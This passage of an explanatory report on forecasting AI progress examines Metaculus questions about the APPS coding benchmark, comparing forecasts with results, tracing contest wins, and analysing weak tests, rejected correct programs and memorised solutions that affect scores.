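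Some Metaculus forecasts look much closer than those for APPS. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best score by 2025. The community forecast 95% and the result was 94.8%, but the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, so forecasters could adjust as scores came in. Something similar probably happened in one part of Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, about a large set of exam-style questions. The median forecast was 86.6%, the result was 86.4%, and the middle half of the forecast was only 2.3 points wide. For APPS, the middle half was 13 points wide in 2022 and almost 22 in 2023, which suggests that forecasters didn't already know roughly what the results would be.

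A survey that fixed its forecasts well in advance is a better test. In the survey, conducted around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how AI would do on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
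| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five median forecasts were too low, though two of them only slightly. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, the listed benchmark most similar to APPS, the forecast was 7 points too high. Some respondents had reasoned that AI companies were competing hard on that benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly towards the maximum once they start to improve.

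The errors depend on which scores are used. Epoch AI's review first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and a correction raised it to 72.6%, which increased the error from 6 points to almost 13. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro and covers five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other recent models might have scored higher.

The people in that survey expected fast progress, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. They were not representative of forecasters in general, and other groups did differently on the same benchmarks. In February 2025, the median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 65.7%, 25 points above the 40.7% in Epoch AI's review.

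*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that most people instead underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, would be 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the public, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September.

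Todd gives two reasons for these misses. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also thought about scores in the wrong way, because on a steady exponential trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A benchmark with very low scores can therefore be only a few doublings from a high score. Between 2021 and 2022, scores on introductory APPS problems rose from Codex's 4.14% to code-davinci-002's 29.3%, which is nearly three doublings in 16 months. The median forecast for 2022 implied only one and a half.

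## Why are the questions about harder problems difficult to settle?

AI systems can very probably solve more than 80% of the competition problems in APPS, but nobody appears to have published results on the full set that show it. The highest full-set scores with one submission are still those from October 2023, which were 15.08% for competition problems and 32.96% for interview problems. Even a new score would need careful interpretation, because the APPS tests accept some wrong programs and may reject some correct ones.

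### How the estimates have moved

Question 7398 is about AI solving over 80% of competition problems. Estimates from its first four years are hard to find, but copies of Metaculus pages show how the forecast has changed since March 2025.

| Date of copy | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2029 | 139 |
| Early July 2025 | 8 April 2027 | 31 July 2025 to 7 November 2029 | 139 |
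| Later in July 2025 | 5 April 2027 | 21 July 2025 to 12 November 2029 | 140 |
| September 2025 | 12 May 2027 | 10 September 2025 to 2 March 2030 | 141 |
| October 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 27 September 2025 to 21 February 2030 | 141 |
| June 2026 | 27 October 2027 | – | 143 |

Metaculus also displays its estimates next to related questions. The September figures appeared beside Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), the October figures beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), and the June figures beside Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*. The June figures are headed "AI Competency on Competitive Programming", but the number of forecasters suggests that they belong to the same question, which was still open.

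Between July 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved almost seven months later, even though AI was getting much better at programming. Forecasters probably moved their dates because no one had announced a score, not because they had grown more doubtful of AI's ability. Only four people joined the question between March 2025 and June 2026, so a few updates could have moved the median.

The October range is also odd. That copy includes news headlines from 11 October 2025, yet the 25th percentile was 27 September, so the community was giving a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that a system had already succeeded and that Metaculus would backdate the resolution, while others may not have updated old forecasts. Anyone sure that no qualifying score existed should have read the forecast as later than May 2027, because without the quarter of the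 probability that lay in the past, the median would have been around 2028.

The estimate for question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has instead moved earlier. Copies on Longterm Wiki show April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. In June it was November 2032. On 6 December 2026, Metaculus gave 15 April 2030, about two and a half years earlier than the June estimate.

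The APPS score is one of four conditions for general AI, so the date depends on whichever condition takes longest to meet. In June 2026, the estimates for the two questions were five years apart, so forecasters apparently didn't expect programming to be the last condition met.

### Contest victories

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring together some of the world's best competitive programmers each year in two divisions. In one, contestants try to get the best result they can on an open-ended problem. The other has mathematically difficult problems that require exact, efficient solutions, which is much closer to APPS. In 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the open-ended division, but OpenAI's models weren't good enough to compete in the division with exact solutions.

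According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI won both divisions of the competition in July 2026. In the algorithmic division, its system solved all five problems within the seven-hour contest, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

This is strong evidence that AI can score above 80% on APPS competition problems. Some APPS problems come from AtCoder. A system that solves problems too hard for world finalists should solve at least 801 of the 1,000 competition problems, provided the tests work.

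A perfect result on five AtCoder problems is not an APPS score, and five problems are too few to establish a percentage. If they were a random sample, a system with a true success rate of 80% would still solve all five about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Any inference from the result to APPS accuracy also depends on how hard the problems were. AtCoder lets contestants resubmit after a wrong answer, so a perfect result doesn't require five correct first tries.

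An earlier contest is closer to the wording of question 7398. In September 2025, an OpenAI system attempted the 12 problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, whose level APPS is explicitly meant to match. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reported that the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems (92%) and that the hardest took nine submissions. However, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote candidate programs and the system chose which ones to submit, so it wrote more than one program even though it made only one submission for most problems.

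Other results from 2025 were less impressive. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from informatics olympiads. GPT-5 did best but solved only 63%, even though each model wrote eight programs per problem and was scored on the best one. At the end of 2025, it was therefore still doubtful whether a publicly available model could pass 80% on hard contest problems, although the AtCoder result removes most of the doubt about the best systems.

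### Would other evidence count?

The title of question 7398 mentions only "competition-level coding problems", so if it is read literally, the contest score of 11 out of 12 would be enough. Metaculus evidently didn't read it that way. The median forecast was still in May 2027 a month after the contest, and the question was open the following June. The question's author had defined success as more than 80% strict accuracy on the APPS competition problems, and if the official criteria follow that definition, no contest result can meet them.

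The criteria for general AI are more flexible in places. In the copy on Manifold, a "sufficiently similar" demonstration can replace the Turing test or the model car task, but not the APPS condition. However, the question can also resolve through a credible statement by the developers or a committee vote, and either could rely on contest results without an APPS run. A single system would still have to meet all the conditions, so a specialised programming system wouldn't qualify.

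Metaculus has had less trouble settling questions about contests, which routinely publish their results. An APPS score exists only if somebody runs the benchmark. RyanBeck's question about Codeforces closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved as "No" five days later. A commenter on Manifold notes that Metaculus has also resolved its question about an AI winning gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

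### Wrong programs that pass

About a third of the 5,000 test problems in APPS have only two or three test cases (890 have two and 765 have three). Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the problems with two test cases come mainly from Kattis, and that they included these problems because competition problems were scarce. The weakest tests are therefore probably concentrated in the competition level, which question 7398 is about.

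When a problem has only a few tests, a program can pass by luck. If every answer is either YES or NO, a program that guesses at random has a one in four chance of passing two tests, but only about a one in two million chance of passing 21, which is about the average for APPS. A system that can submit 1,000 guessing programs is almost certain to get at least one past two tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand all the programs from GPT-Neo that had passed problems with two or three tests.

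| | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 890 | 765 |
| Programs that passed | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong programs among them | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong programs as a share of those that passed | 8/12 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |
| False positive rate in the APPS paper | 8/886 = 0.9% | 1/760 = 0.1% |

The rates in the last row are false positive rates in the usual sense, the share of GPT-Neo's wrong programs that passed. The number of wrong programs is the total number of problems minus those GPT-Neo really solved, which is 890 − 4 = 886 for two tests and 765 − 5 = 760 for three. However, the rates were low largely because GPT-Neo was a weak model, and most of its programs failed even easy tests.

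When a model solves very few problems, even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate its score. On the problems with two tests, GPT-Neo appeared to solve 12 of 890 (1.3%) but actually solved four (0.4%). Its measured score was therefore three times its true score, although the false positive rate was below 1%.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they developed AlphaCode. They checked one passing program from their 1-billion-parameter model for each of 50 APPS problems and found that about 60% were wrong. The model had written 10,000 programs per problem, which gave wrong ones many chances to pass, so the share of wrong programs would probably be lower with a single attempt.

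Li and colleagues created more tests for their own collection of problems, CodeContests, by altering existing inputs. They kept a new test only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. They also removed evaluation problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests. Among the programs that passed, the share that were wrong fell to 4%, although many others were correct but too slow.

Weak tests matter less for a strong model, because it writes fewer wrong programs, but they could still lift its score over a threshold. Suppose a model correctly solves 76% of the competition problems and a fifth of its wrong programs pass anyway. Its score would be 76 + 24/5 = 80.8%, just enough for question 7398.

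### Correct programs that fail

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the tests never reject a correct program, because the tests came from websites with many users. But some problems have several correct answers, such as a problem that asks for any shortest route between two cities. Contest websites use checking programs that handle such problems, whereas a benchmark that stores only one expected output can reject the other correct ones.

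*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that 35 of the 122 CodeContests test problems with Python solutions (29%) had tests that rejected at least one program listed as correct. This figure doesn't measure APPS. Tests that reject one correct program may also accept others, so a model can still pass if it happens to print the expected answer. The same check could be run on many APPS problems, since the benchmark comes with 232,421 programs written by people.

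If the tests for enough problems reject every correct program, a model can't reach a threshold with correct programs alone. Suppose this is true of 12% of the interview problems, or 360 out of 3,000. A perfect model would solve the other 2,640 and score 88%, which is 60 problems short of the 2,700 needed for the general AI question. It could make up the difference only with memorised outputs or wrong programs that happen to satisfy the faulty tests.

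A smaller number of faulty problems would still raise the bar. If a share $d$ of the problems can't be solved, a model that needs a score of $t$ must have an accuracy of

$$\frac{t}{1-d}$$

on the rest. With 5% faulty problems, a score of 90% requires 94.7% accuracy on the others, and with 10% it requires perfection. The 80% threshold leaves more room. Even with 12% faulty problems, a model could reach it by solving 90.9% of the others.

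### Published solutions and newer benchmarks

The APPS problems were on public websites before the benchmark came out in May 2021, and people often post their solutions online. Models trained on internet text have probably seen many of them, so a high score could partly reflect memory.

To guard against memorised solutions, Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the GitHub code they used to train GPT-2. They removed repositories whose keywords suggested common programming exercises, and code containing functions with the same names and inputs as those in the starter code of many APPS problems. They didn't apply this filtering to GPT-Neo's earlier training data, which also included GitHub code, and GPT-Neo got the best overall score. The criteria for general AI include no rule about training data, so a score that relied on memorised solutions would apparently count.

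Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems, so researchers can test a model on problems that appeared after its training data was collected. LiveOIBench uses only olympiads from 2023 onwards, with regular updates planned. It also includes the organisers' own tests, an average of 60 per problem. As Zou and colleagues point out, sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder don't release their private tests, so benchmarks based on those sites often have incomplete tests. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also draws on premier programming competitions for harder problems.

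AI companies now have little reason to publish APPS scores. A high score would raise suspicions that the model had memorised the solutions, and winning a programming contest is more convincing. Researchers who still use APPS may test only a small sample of it. As models improve, researchers therefore become less likely to produce the scores needed to settle these questions.

### Runs that would settle the thresholds

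For question 7398, someone would have to test one named model on all 1,000 competition problems, generating one program per problem and running it on every test case. The threshold is 801 correct programs. The safest design would give the model only the problem statement and wouldn't let it run any code. A second run could let it test drafts on the examples, with a separate score in case Metaculus also counts that as a first try.

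The APPS condition in question 5121 requires the same kind of run on the 3,000 interview problems, with at least 2,700 correct. A current model may consider several solutions in its reasoning before it answers. That should still count as top-1 accuracy, because the criteria exclude only choosing the best of several outputs.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. GPT-5 used fewer than 20,000 reasoning tokens (pieces of words) per problem on LiveOIBench. At that rate, all 4,000 interview and competition problems would take at most 80 million tokens, or about $800 at GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million.

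The testers should publish the programs and check by hand a sample of those that pass, especially for problems with only two or three tests. They should also run the human solutions to find faulty problems, and try the model on recent problems of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the recent problems would suggest that the model had memorised APPS solutions. If faulty problems alone kept a model below 2,700, a committee vote could still settle whether it qualified.
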